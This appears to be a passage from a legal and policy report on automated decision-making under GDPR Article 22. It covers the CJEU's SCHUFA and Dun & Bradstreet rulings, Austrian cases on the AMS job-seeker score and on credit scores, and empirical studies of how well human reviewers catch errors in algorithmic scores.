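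Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, accepted this division of labour on 28 January 2014, when it dismissed a claim against SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the state data protection authority LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2014), the claimant's car finance had at first fallen through because SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information. She wanted to know more about how SCHUFA had calculated her score. In the court's view, scoring only prepares a decision if a person at the lender still has to make it. Having a bank employee make the decision could therefore keep both companies outside the strict rules, since the agency made no decision and the bank's was not automated.

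### How the Court of Justice classified the score

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this approach on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score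 was itself an automated decision.

The CJEU examined the conditions of Article 22 in turn, starting with whether there was a decision. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". The CJEU concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

The Court of Justice spent one paragraph on the requirement that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing. It found the requirement met because SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court had described the calculation as automated.

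The bank employee's role was relevant only to the last condition, that the effects be serious enough. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU inferred that the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The CJEU did not have to decide whether the employee's involvement was meaningful, because it was classifying the score, not the refusal. So the judgment does not add to the regulators' test of what a human reviewer must do.

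The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If a score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have made an automated decision and so would not have to explain the score's logic. The bank might owe the applicant that explanation, but it generally doesn't have the information. The CJEU therefore held that a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

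The CJEU also held that Article 22 is "a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An agency whose scores count as decisions therefore needs an exception even if no one complains.

The obvious candidate for a German law authorising such scoring was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it was enough, because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that national law could not authorise profiling that breached the GDPR's general rules. Michalsons, a South African law firm, notes that the case went back to Wiesbaden to settle this question. South African courts may consult the judgment on section 71 but need not follow it. In Germany, a bill proposed replacing section 31 with a new provision on scoring, and an expert opinion submitted to the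 Bundestag, the German parliament, welcomed the proposal.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The judgment describes in several ways how much the bank must rely on the score. The bank must "draw strongly" on it, or the score must play "a determining role", and in OQ's case a low score almost always meant a refusal. The language of the case was German, and the German text uses *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively" than to "strongly". Readers who rely on the English version alone might set the threshold too low.

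Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, regards SCHUFA as a clear-cut case because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion. The idea of a determining role will be harder to apply elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people with low agency scores apply to each of four banks:

| How the bank uses the score | Applicants refused | Is the agency's score a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below a cut-off | 1,000 | Yes |
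| An officer reads each file but needs head office's permission to approve | 970 | Almost certainly |
| An officer weighs the score together with income and debts | 700 | Unclear |
| An officer decides without the score, which then sets the interest rate | 600 | Not for the refusals, but possibly for the interest rate |

The bank that refuses 700 people may rely on the score less than it appears to, because people with low scores often have low incomes and large debts too. The officer might have refused 600 of the 700 without seeing the score, in which case it changed the result for only 100 people. Finding out would require comparing applicants with similar finances but different scores, and only the bank has the data to do that.

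The CJEU did not say who must prove how strongly a bank relied on a score, because it could take the Wiesbaden court's finding as given. The controller must demonstrate compliance, and the agency is the controller for the score, but the bank holds the records. An agency could ask its customers how they use its scores and write a reporting duty into their contracts. If it chose not to ask, a court should be reluctant to accept that the agency could not have known how its scores were used.

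Compliance's *EuGH zum Scoring* (2024), an article in a German magazine, suggests that agencies could adapt by relying more on consent, obliging banks to take further data into account, or calculating scores as processors on the banks' instructions rather than as controllers. Consent is doubtful if applicants cannot get a loan without it. Obliging banks to consider further data could improve decisions, but it could also produce the equivalent of token review, for instance if a bank gave the age of the applicant's account 2% of the weight in its assessment. If agencies became processors, each bank would be responsible for the score as well as the refusal. This might suit applicants, who would have only one company to deal with.

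### What the judgment does to human-involved decisions

The SCHUFA judgment brings part of a human-involved decision under the strict rules for solely automated decisions. Under the regulators' test, a recruiter who reads every application but gives an automated score nine-tenths of the weight makes human-involved decisions. But if an outside firm supplies the score, the score itself is now probably an automated decision. The European Parliament had sought a similar result with the word "predominantly", but under SCHUFA the duties fall on the firm that supplies the score.

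This limits what a rejected loan applicant gains. If the agency relies on consent or the contract exception, it must offer her human intervention, but its staff can only correct the score, not approve the loan. She may then have to reapply to the bank with the corrected score.

It was also unclear whether the judgment applied to an organisation that calculates its own scores. The CJEU had emphasised that three parties were involved, and a bank with its own scoring software has all the information an applicant might want. An Austrian court considered this question two weeks later.

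### The Austrian job-seekers' score

AMS, the Austrian public employment service, began developing a system called AMAS in 2016 to help its advisers assess job-seekers. AMAS estimated how likely a job-seeker was to be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It used age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and how long AMS had been handling the case. It left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing. Each job-seeker was then placed in a group with high, medium or low prospects, and the adviser was to use this grouping as a starting point for discussing what support the person needed.

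AMS planned to make the system compulsory from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited it from that date unless AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that AMS's internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but argued that nobody could enforce those guidelines against AMS and that some advisers might rely on the score alone. It also warned that advisers had less time for each consultation and might routinely adopt the score.

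The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, relying on AMS's instructions and training. It considered the risk of routine acceptance a question of how AMS made sure advisers followed the rules, not of whether the processing itself was lawful.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, waited for the SCHUFA judgment and then set this ruling aside. Advisers had the final say on each job-seeker's group, but in SCHUFA the bank also had the final say on OQ's loan. The advisers' instructions and training might show that they did not rely exclusively on the score, but did not rule out that it was decisive. The lower court therefore had to find out what else the advisers would consider and how much weight they would give it.

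The Verwaltungsgerichtshof thus applied SCHUFA to a single organisation, although the gap between two companies had been one of the CJEU's main reasons. It noted that the separation between an automated result and the decision it shapes may be purely formal. This reasoning has some merit, since a decisive score affects a job-seeker in the same way whoever calculates it. But if other courts agree, an employer with its own scoring software will need an exception for the scores even when a recruiter reads every application, provided that she relies heavily enough on the scores. That would come close to the Parliament's rejected text.

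The outcome of the AMS case depended on this classification, because the system satisfied the general rules. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found that Austrian legislation described AMS's tasks and the data it could use clearly enough to permit an assessment of job prospects, even one based partly on health data. But the legislation did not authorise an automated decision with the safeguards Article 22 requires. The score was therefore lawful if it only informed the advisers and probably unlawful if it was decisive.

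On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules public employment service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court confirmed the advisers' full authority to decide. That authority alone should not have been enough after the 2023 ruling, under which the test was how much the score would actually influence decisions. But the court presumably had little practice to examine. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had already had to delete the data and had abandoned the project.

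After five years, the litigation established that AMS could have used the system, but by then AMS no longer had it. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, use the case to discuss wider risks to transparency and procedural fairness. A job-seeker could face those risks whether the score decided her group or only influenced it.

### Scores without a known decision

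Other Austrian cases concerned credit scores that may or may not have led to a refusal. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a consumer's score at a credit agency. The company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments if a score was too low. Two years later the consumer asked the agency about the data it held, and the data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the order because the agency's customers treated its scores as a decisive factor.

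In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) set that judgment aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made a decision about this consumer based on the score. The mere possibility of such a decision was not enough. The agency had complained that it was being held responsible for a decision nobody had identified. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had already taken the same position in December 2025 and described its case law as settled.

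It is reasonable to require a decision before someone can demand an explanation of it, but proving that a decision was made can be hard. An online shop may leave "pay by invoice" off the checkout page, so the customer never learns that the shop refused anything. The ordinary right of access can reveal which companies looked up a score, but not what they did with it.

The requirement is also hard to apply to the prohibition, because an agency needs an exception when it calculates the score and may not yet know whether the buyer will rely on that score. The 2026 ruling concerned only the right to information, so courts could still treat the prohibition differently, for example by asking how an agency's customers normally use its scores.

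People who don't know which of two companies made a decision can complain about both. The privacy organisation noyb did this in August 2024 on behalf of someone in dispute with the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), dealt with the case as a single complaint.

### What the agency must explain

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the person can ask how the agency arrived at it. The CJEU described what the answer must contain in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had turned a customer down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet the score that the agency disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

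An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A second court appointed an expert to work out what the agency still had to tell her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value. The agency would also have had to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

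In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used and how, and the complexity of the agency's system did not excuse it from explaining this.

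The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person concerned how far different data would have changed the result. This could help the loan applicant from the first section a great deal. If the agency told her that she would have passed with a monthly income of €2,400 instead of €1,700, she would probably notice that the lower figure came from her parental leave. But if it said only that smaller debts would have raised her score, she might never find the mistake about her income. The agency must therefore also tell her which data it used.

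The word "actually" also means that an agency cannot meet its duty by describing a simplified model it did not use. If the result Dun & Bradstreet sent to the phone company differed from the one it showed the customer, it had to explain the difference.

An agency can no longer refuse access outright by citing trade secrets. It must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. SCHUFA's answer to OQ, that the factors and weights were secret, would now lead to the authority or a court examining them.

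The judgment also largely settled whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The CJEU found one in Article 15, which is binding, unlike Recital 71. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. That reasoning would apply equally to a decision in which a human took part, but the ruling covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, so an applicant whose bank gave the score moderate weight cannot invoke it.

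### Three accounts of where a decision lies

Many procedures have more than two stages, which makes it harder to say where the decision is taken. Binns and Veale examined such procedures in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), before the CJEU ruled. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a housing company for ten flats. Its software rejects 300, ranks the other 700 and sends the top 100 to a manager, who reads those applications carefully and chooses ten tenants.

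Binns and Veale's analysis raises five difficulties for a case like this:

- The procedure includes careful human work, but 900 applicants receive none of it.
- The decision could be the first rejection, the ranking or the manager's choice.
- A low ranking could cost anyone a flat, but it is unclear whether the law should look at that possibility or only at what happened to each person.
- The manager cannot choose any of the 900, however good her judgment is, because the software has already removed them.
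- A regulator who examines only the manager's work may overlook the earlier stages, which mattered more to most applicants.

They doubted that courts could find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic cases. The courts have since answered some of these questions. After SCHUFA, an early stage can be a decision in its own right if the final result depends on it strongly enough, which would cover the 900 applicants. In their rulings on credit scores, Austrian courts look at what happened to the person, at least where someone asks for an explanation. Both approaches still require examining each procedure in detail.

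Palmiotto starts from what the software does. Studying migration and asylum, Palmiotto distinguishes three uses of automation that leave the final decision to an official:

- **Triage** sorts cases. The UK received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay after Brexit, and software assigned them to caseworkers according to their complexity.
- **Suspicion** marks people for investigation. Another British system rated couples who planned to marry as red or green to detect sham marriages. A red rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to 70 days.
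- **Evidence** supports or undermines a claim. Canadian authorities withdrew refugee status from two sisters from Somalia largely because facial recognition software had matched them with photographs of Kenyan citizens.

Palmiotto argues that none of these is an automated decision under Article 22, because officials still exercise judgment, and that the people affected should rely on other rights instead. For example, someone facing automated evidence should be able to see and challenge it, as with any other evidence.

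This approach avoids much of the argument about how far an official relied on the software, but it may rule out Article 22 too early. If officials in an EU country investigated almost every couple with a red rating, a court that followed the Austrian reasoning in the AMS case could treat the rating itself as a decision. A 70-day delay to a wedding would arguably be a significant effect. The triage example is weaker, since a complex rating may only send the case to a more experienced caseworker. But even triage can do harm. Palmiotto describes a British visa system that used nationality to determine how closely officials examined an application. The government defended it as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", but applicants of certain nationalities were more likely to be refused.

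In cases about state security measures, the CJEU has required human review of automated results without first deciding whether the decision would otherwise be solely automated. The cases, which Palmiotto discusses, concerned the screening of air passengers and communications data. The court required a human to re-examine every match individually before the authorities took any measure against the person. For passenger screening, it added that governments must provide enough staff and resources for this review.

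Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify the human's role by what would happen if the human did nothing. The role is constitutive if the procedure would stop, and corrective if the procedure would produce a result anyway and the human could only prevent or change it. A loan officer who must approve each refusal has a constitutive role, even if the approval is pure routine. An officer who can stop refusals before the software sends them out at midnight has a corrective role.

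This distinction explains why a human's formal role in a procedure is a poor measure of protection. An officer who clicks "confirm" 400 times a day is necessary to every refusal but may improve none of them, while a well-prepared supervisor who intervenes in ten cases could prevent ten mistakes. Baum and Laux criticise Article 22 because its wording seems to make only a human's presence relevant. That criticism is fair to the wording but less fair to the law in practice, since the regulators' test and the Uber appeal already require the human to have real influence.

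They also distinguish the human's causal role from how the human thinks. A loan officer may form her own view of an applicant and then compare it with the score. Or she may have worked with the scores for so long that she now assesses risk the way the software calculates it. She could then refuse a loan before looking at the score and still be relying on it. The bank's records would show an independent judgment, and neither she nor a court could easily tell how much the score had influenced it.

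Whether someone is a gate or a switch also depends on which steps one counts as part of the procedure. The bank employee was a gate in OQ's loan application but had no part in SCHUFA's calculation. Baum and Laux acknowledge that their distinction cannot be used to determine whether the score is legally a decision. It is more useful for seeing what an organisation changes when it redesigns its procedures. If a bank stopped requiring the officer's approval and instead let the officer object before midnight, a refusal would no longer require the officer to act. Under Article 22, the bank would still have to show that the officer had really considered the applicant's file.

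## What studies show about human reviewers, 2018 to 2026

A bank has fewer legal duties to a loan applicant if an officer has really considered the file than if software alone refuses the loan. The officer's review protects applicants only if it makes mistakes less likely or benefits them in some other way. Researchers have mostly tested whether human review reduces mistakes, studying officials in job centres and at a child-welfare hotline, and professionals in simulated hiring and lending.

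The results are mostly discouraging, because reviewers often follow wrong recommendations and override sound ones. But staff at a hotline in the United States noticed many wrong scores, and how they worked suggests what reviewers need.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or trusting a computer too readily, can lead to errors of commission or omission. A loan officer makes an error of commission if she refuses an applicant because of a low score, even though the file shows that the parental leave that lowered it has ended. She makes an error of omission if she approves an application with a forged payslip because the software raised no alert.

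People also make the opposite mistake, called *algorithm aversion*. After seeing a program err, they disregard it even though it is still more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that research on automation bias has mostly concerned tasks with an answer someone could check, such as a medical diagnosis or a fault in a cockpit. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned forecasts, such as how well a student will do or whether a defendant will be rearrested. Predicting whether someone will repay a loan is also forecasting, so one cannot assume that loan officers always defer to the score.

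People rely more on software when they are short of time or the task is complicated, and less when they have to account for their decisions. Training helps only to a limited extent. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

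Green's examples from criminal justice include both kinds of mistake. Police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The judges may have erred towards detention because they hear about released defendants who commit crimes, but never about detained defendants who would not have committed any.

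### What a reviewer does to the number of errors

A reviewer can correct many mistakes and still barely improve the overall result. In a hypothetical example, software decides 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20% of the errors, or 200 cases, but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,000 correct decisions, which adds 180 errors. That leaves 980 errors, only 20 fewer than before.

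The reviewer changed 380 results (3.8%), and nearly half of those changes were wrong. Her override rate shows that she was willing to disagree with the software, but not how often she was right to do so.

Whether review reduces errors depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong results from sound ones and on how many of each there are. If there are nine sound results for every error, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to overturn an error as a sound result. The reviewer in the example is ten times as likely, which is just enough. The table shows how the result changes with other figures.

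| Invented case (10,000 decisions) | Errors before review | Corrected | Newly introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 980 |
| She overturns 3% of sound results | 1,000 | 200 | 270 | 1,070 |
| Better software, same reviewer | 100 | 20 | 198 | 278 |
| She corrects 60% and overturns 1% of sound results | 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 490 |

The case with better software is the most troubling for the law, because a reviewer who reduced errors when the software was poor can add to them as it improves. If only one result in 100 is wrong, she must be more than 99 times as likely to overturn an error as a sound result to reduce the total number of errors. She might come to trust the better software and override it less often, but that would prevent some of her corrections as well as some of the new errors, so she could still make the results worse overall.

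The total also does not show who bears the errors. The 180 people whose correct results the reviewer overturned were worse off because a human took part. In a bank that reviews only refusals, these errors would be loans to people who could not repay them, which would harm the bank and might harm the borrowers too.

### Polish job centres

Real override rates can be much lower than in the example. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined the help they could apply for. The software used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and answers given in an interview. About two thirds were in a middle group that received most of the resources. Around 30% were in a group for people with serious difficulties, such as addiction or chronic disease, and in practice job centres offered them little.

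Clerks could accept or refuse the software's choice. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reports early statistics suggesting that clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. The main reason was lack of time to consider cases in detail, but clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In the invented example, a reviewer who changed 1% of the results could correct at most 100 of the 1,000 errors.

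This low rate is not reassuring, because there is little reason to think the software was rarely wrong. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the group that received little help. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed.

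The override rate may still understate how much clerks influenced the results. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as only part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected. A clerk could presumably do this during the interview, for instance by changing which of the 22 permitted answers they chose for the main obstacle to finding work. This would then appear in the statistics as agreement with the software, although the clerk had determined the result.

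Clerks could have done little about the shortage of help, even with plenty of time. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (2025) that fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any active support programme in 2011. Before the reform, about 90% belonged to a priority group, so staff had wide discretion over who got a place. The profiling software took over part of that choice but did not create more places. The government withdrew it after the Constitutional Tribunal found that the profiling violated data protection standards on procedural grounds.

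### A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. In August 2016 the county began using a tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicted how likely a child was to be removed from home or reported again, and showed a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

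The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool could miss part of a family's history. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff had seen with those they should have seen. They studied 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

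Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but their choices followed the risk scores more closely afterwards. The share investigated among reports that should have carried the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

Yet they did not rely on the scores alone. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, compared with around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations tended to support these choices. Among the families investigated in that range, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose displayed scores had been too low, but to only 15% of the others.

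Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled that way only because of the fault. Below the highest scores, they did not clearly treat overestimated cases differently from correctly scored ones. They may have had good reasons to investigate some of these families, since the score was only one factor. Even so, the study provides weaker evidence that human review protects families whose risk the tool overestimated than that it protects children whose risk the tool missed.

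The study also tested a kind of mistake that staff were fairly well placed to notice, because they could see the missing history in the county's records. The "correct" score was the one the tool would have shown with the right data, not the truth about the child. If the tool had drawn a bad conclusion from the right data, the records alone would not have revealed it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the staff did well. The staff had heard the call themselves and had the access and time to check the administrative data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired later might never have judged a case without a score, and the study cannot show whether that person would do as well.

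### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment on loan officers and recruiters by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants, 12 times in a row.

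The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they decided how much of a small loan's proceeds to return to the lender. The researchers used these results to train software that predicted who would perform well or repay generously. A professional's pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had actually done.

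Of the professionals, 460 decided without software, 474 received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning had no visible effect on how far people followed the advice, since they were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. Professionals without software had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair program. The generic program led them to discriminate against women and against Italians.

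Gaudeul and colleagues call their participants' behaviour algorithm aversion, although it might look like automation bias. Even when the software rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with the software as without it. Most would have earned more by accepting every recommendation.

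The results are consistent with the final choice being a compromise between the program's bias and the reviewer's. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) correctly concludes that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Still, participants probably discriminated less against women than the generic program would have alone, because they ignored much of its advice, good and bad. They did not pick out the biased recommendations. In another office, where reviewers preferred men, following the advice this loosely could have made a fair program's results worse.

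Other research suggests that reviewers may be selective about which advice they accept. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in which participants received predictions about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm.

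If reviewers do behave this way, an average correction rate can hide a serious inequality. Suppose the 1,000 errors in the invented example are split equally between a majority and a minority group. A reviewer who corrects 30% of the errors affecting the majority and 10% of those affecting the minority still corrects 200 in total, but leaves 350 errors affecting the majority and 450 affecting the minority. Because this inequality comes from the review rather than the software, a rule limited to machine decisions would not cover it, although general equality law might.

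### Combinations of people and software

Each of these studies concerned a particular task, so they cannot show what usually happens when people work with software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

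The combination is compared with the better of the two working alone. If a loan officer is right about 70% of applicants, the software about 80%, and both together about 76%, the combination counts as a loss, even though it is more accurate than the officer alone. The result casts doubt on the idea that adding a person to good software generally improves its decisions, but it doesn't show that software makes people's decisions worse.

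Results also varied around the average. The combination outperformed both people and AI when people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse when the AI alone did better. This is awkward for a law that relies on human reviewers, because a bank usually buys scoring software hoping it will predict repayment better than its staff. AI has also improved greatly since these experiments, which used software from 2024 or earlier. If the pattern holds, losses should become more common unless reviewers can add something the software lacks.

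Evidence about how people review scores may also be a poor guide to how they review text written by a language model. A loan officer can check a score against the file. If a language model has both summarised the file and recommended a refusal, she may never learn of a fact the summary left out. The hotline staff could catch wrong scores largely because they had information about the case that did not come from the tool.

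### Green's objection to human oversight

Green reviewed laws on solely automated decisions, 14 policies that relied on human discretion, and seven that went further by requiring human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that research on reviewers supports none of these approaches, because people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

He makes the same objection to the right to human review after a decision, because a later reviewer may be no better at telling good results from bad ones than an earlier one.

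His criticism of the "meaningful" standard is particularly relevant to the European rules. Official guidance treats frequent agreement with the software as a warning sign that nobody is really reviewing its results, so a controller could try to prove meaningful involvement by encouraging staff to disagree more often. But the reviewer in the invented example disagreed 380 times and achieved almost nothing. Someone who changes sound decisions for bad reasons still meets the legal test, which is whether a person had real influence on the result.

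Green also finds a contradiction in how courts have defended human discretion. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in consulting one that may never do so.

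Green's second main objection is that human oversight makes bad systems easier to accept. An agency can promote its software as more accurate than people, then answer complaints about errors by saying that people have the final word. His examples include the Austrian employment service, which praised its score for job-seekers as objective and precise but also called it only a "second opinion".

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that the planned human review works. The agency could test members of the public first, since they are cheaper to recruit, and then the staff who would do the reviews. The public or an elected body would have to approve the proposal, and the agency would keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards.

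The right amount of human involvement would depend on the task. Software that had proved trustworthy could largely decide cases that needed little discretion, and too much human involvement might then make decisions worse. People would decide alone if the task needed discretion and the software was unreliable. In other cases, they would use software only if tests showed that it improved their decisions.

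Green's verdict on reviewers is a better starting point than assuming that review works, but it is somewhat too general. He mentions the Allegheny study only briefly, before citing other evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgments worse. As far as anyone knows, the Allegheny hotline staff were not exceptional people. They had good sources of information and knew how to use them, and other organisations could copy some of that. Green himself says that whether human oversight can be improved is an open empirical question, and he does not recommend simply removing the humans.

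His proposal also fits public bodies better than banks, since city councils don't vote on private lenders' credit scoring. A lender could still run the experiments and report them in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires. Levitina argues that such an assessment should cover the reviewers, including their competence and a review of their performance. The GDPR sets hardly any standards for the quality of reviewers' decisions, even though their role under it is to check the software's decisions.

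### Conditions for better review

Independent information probably explains much of the difference between the hotline and the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The hotline staff had the call and the original records. Participants in the experiment saw only characteristics that were also available to the software, so they could weigh the facts differently but could not find missing ones. A loan officer who can phone an applicant to ask about a low income has a better chance of improving on the score.

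Reviewers need enough time to read the information they are given. The Polish clerks mostly accepted results they had no time to consider. But extra time won't help much if the officer has nothing to check the score against, and it could even give her more opportunity to persuade herself to override the score wrongly.

Some experiments found that people used software better if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. A loan officer, for example, would write down her view of an application before comparing it with the score. This takes longer than confirming a recommendation, but it creates a record of what she thought before she saw the score.

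Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. Professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they got no feedback on how their decisions or the software's had turned out, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. Feedback is especially hard to get in lending, because a bank finds out which of its borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. An officer who wrongly refuses good applicants may never discover the mistake unless the bank approves a small sample of doubtful applications and tracks the results.

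Formal authority to override a system has little effect when reviewers are afraid to use it. Polish clerks could reject the software's result but worried about how their supervisors would react. Hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case labelled mandatory, yet they left about a third of these cases uninvestigated. Requiring approval therefore does not necessarily prevent overrides, at least where staff can give good reasons and expect a fair hearing.

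Explanations of a model's predictions do not reliably help human reviewers catch its errors. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) states that people tend to accept a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the prediction is correct. Green cites similar findings, including experiments in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors. An explanation can still help the applicant find a mistake.

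Human reviewers could also focus on cases where the software's output is uncertain. In a later case study of lending, HIIG considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. Sargeant and colleagues are more sceptical, because nobody yet knows whether an applicant will repay, and a loan officer has no more information about the future than the model has.

They compare two designs under British law. In *selective abstention*, the software hides predictions that are too uncertain, and the officer decides those cases unaided. In *selective friction*, the officer sees every prediction, but uncertain ones carry a yellow flag. The software measures uncertainty as entropy, which is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability of repayment. Entropy is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. With a threshold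 of 0.9, for example, the software would flag applicants whose estimated chance of repaying is between about 32% and 68%.

A threshold like this can affect groups differently even though it is the same for everyone. Lenders often have less complete records on people they refused in the past, so the software's predictions about them are more likely to be uncertain. Under abstention, those applicants would more often face a slower process that depends on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the yellow flag for legal reasons, because the officer can still see the prediction, but they are uncertain whether it would improve decisions. People often struggle to interpret information about uncertainty, so a bank would have to test the flag with its own staff.

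### What error rates leave out

An error rate also depends on what counts as an error. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic lending program predicted repayment correctly in 91.7% of cases, and the fair program in 84.5%. By that measure, a reviewer who refused to count gender or nationality against an applicant would sometimes have turned a "correct" result into an error. Most people would still want her to refuse, and refusing would be in line with European equality law.

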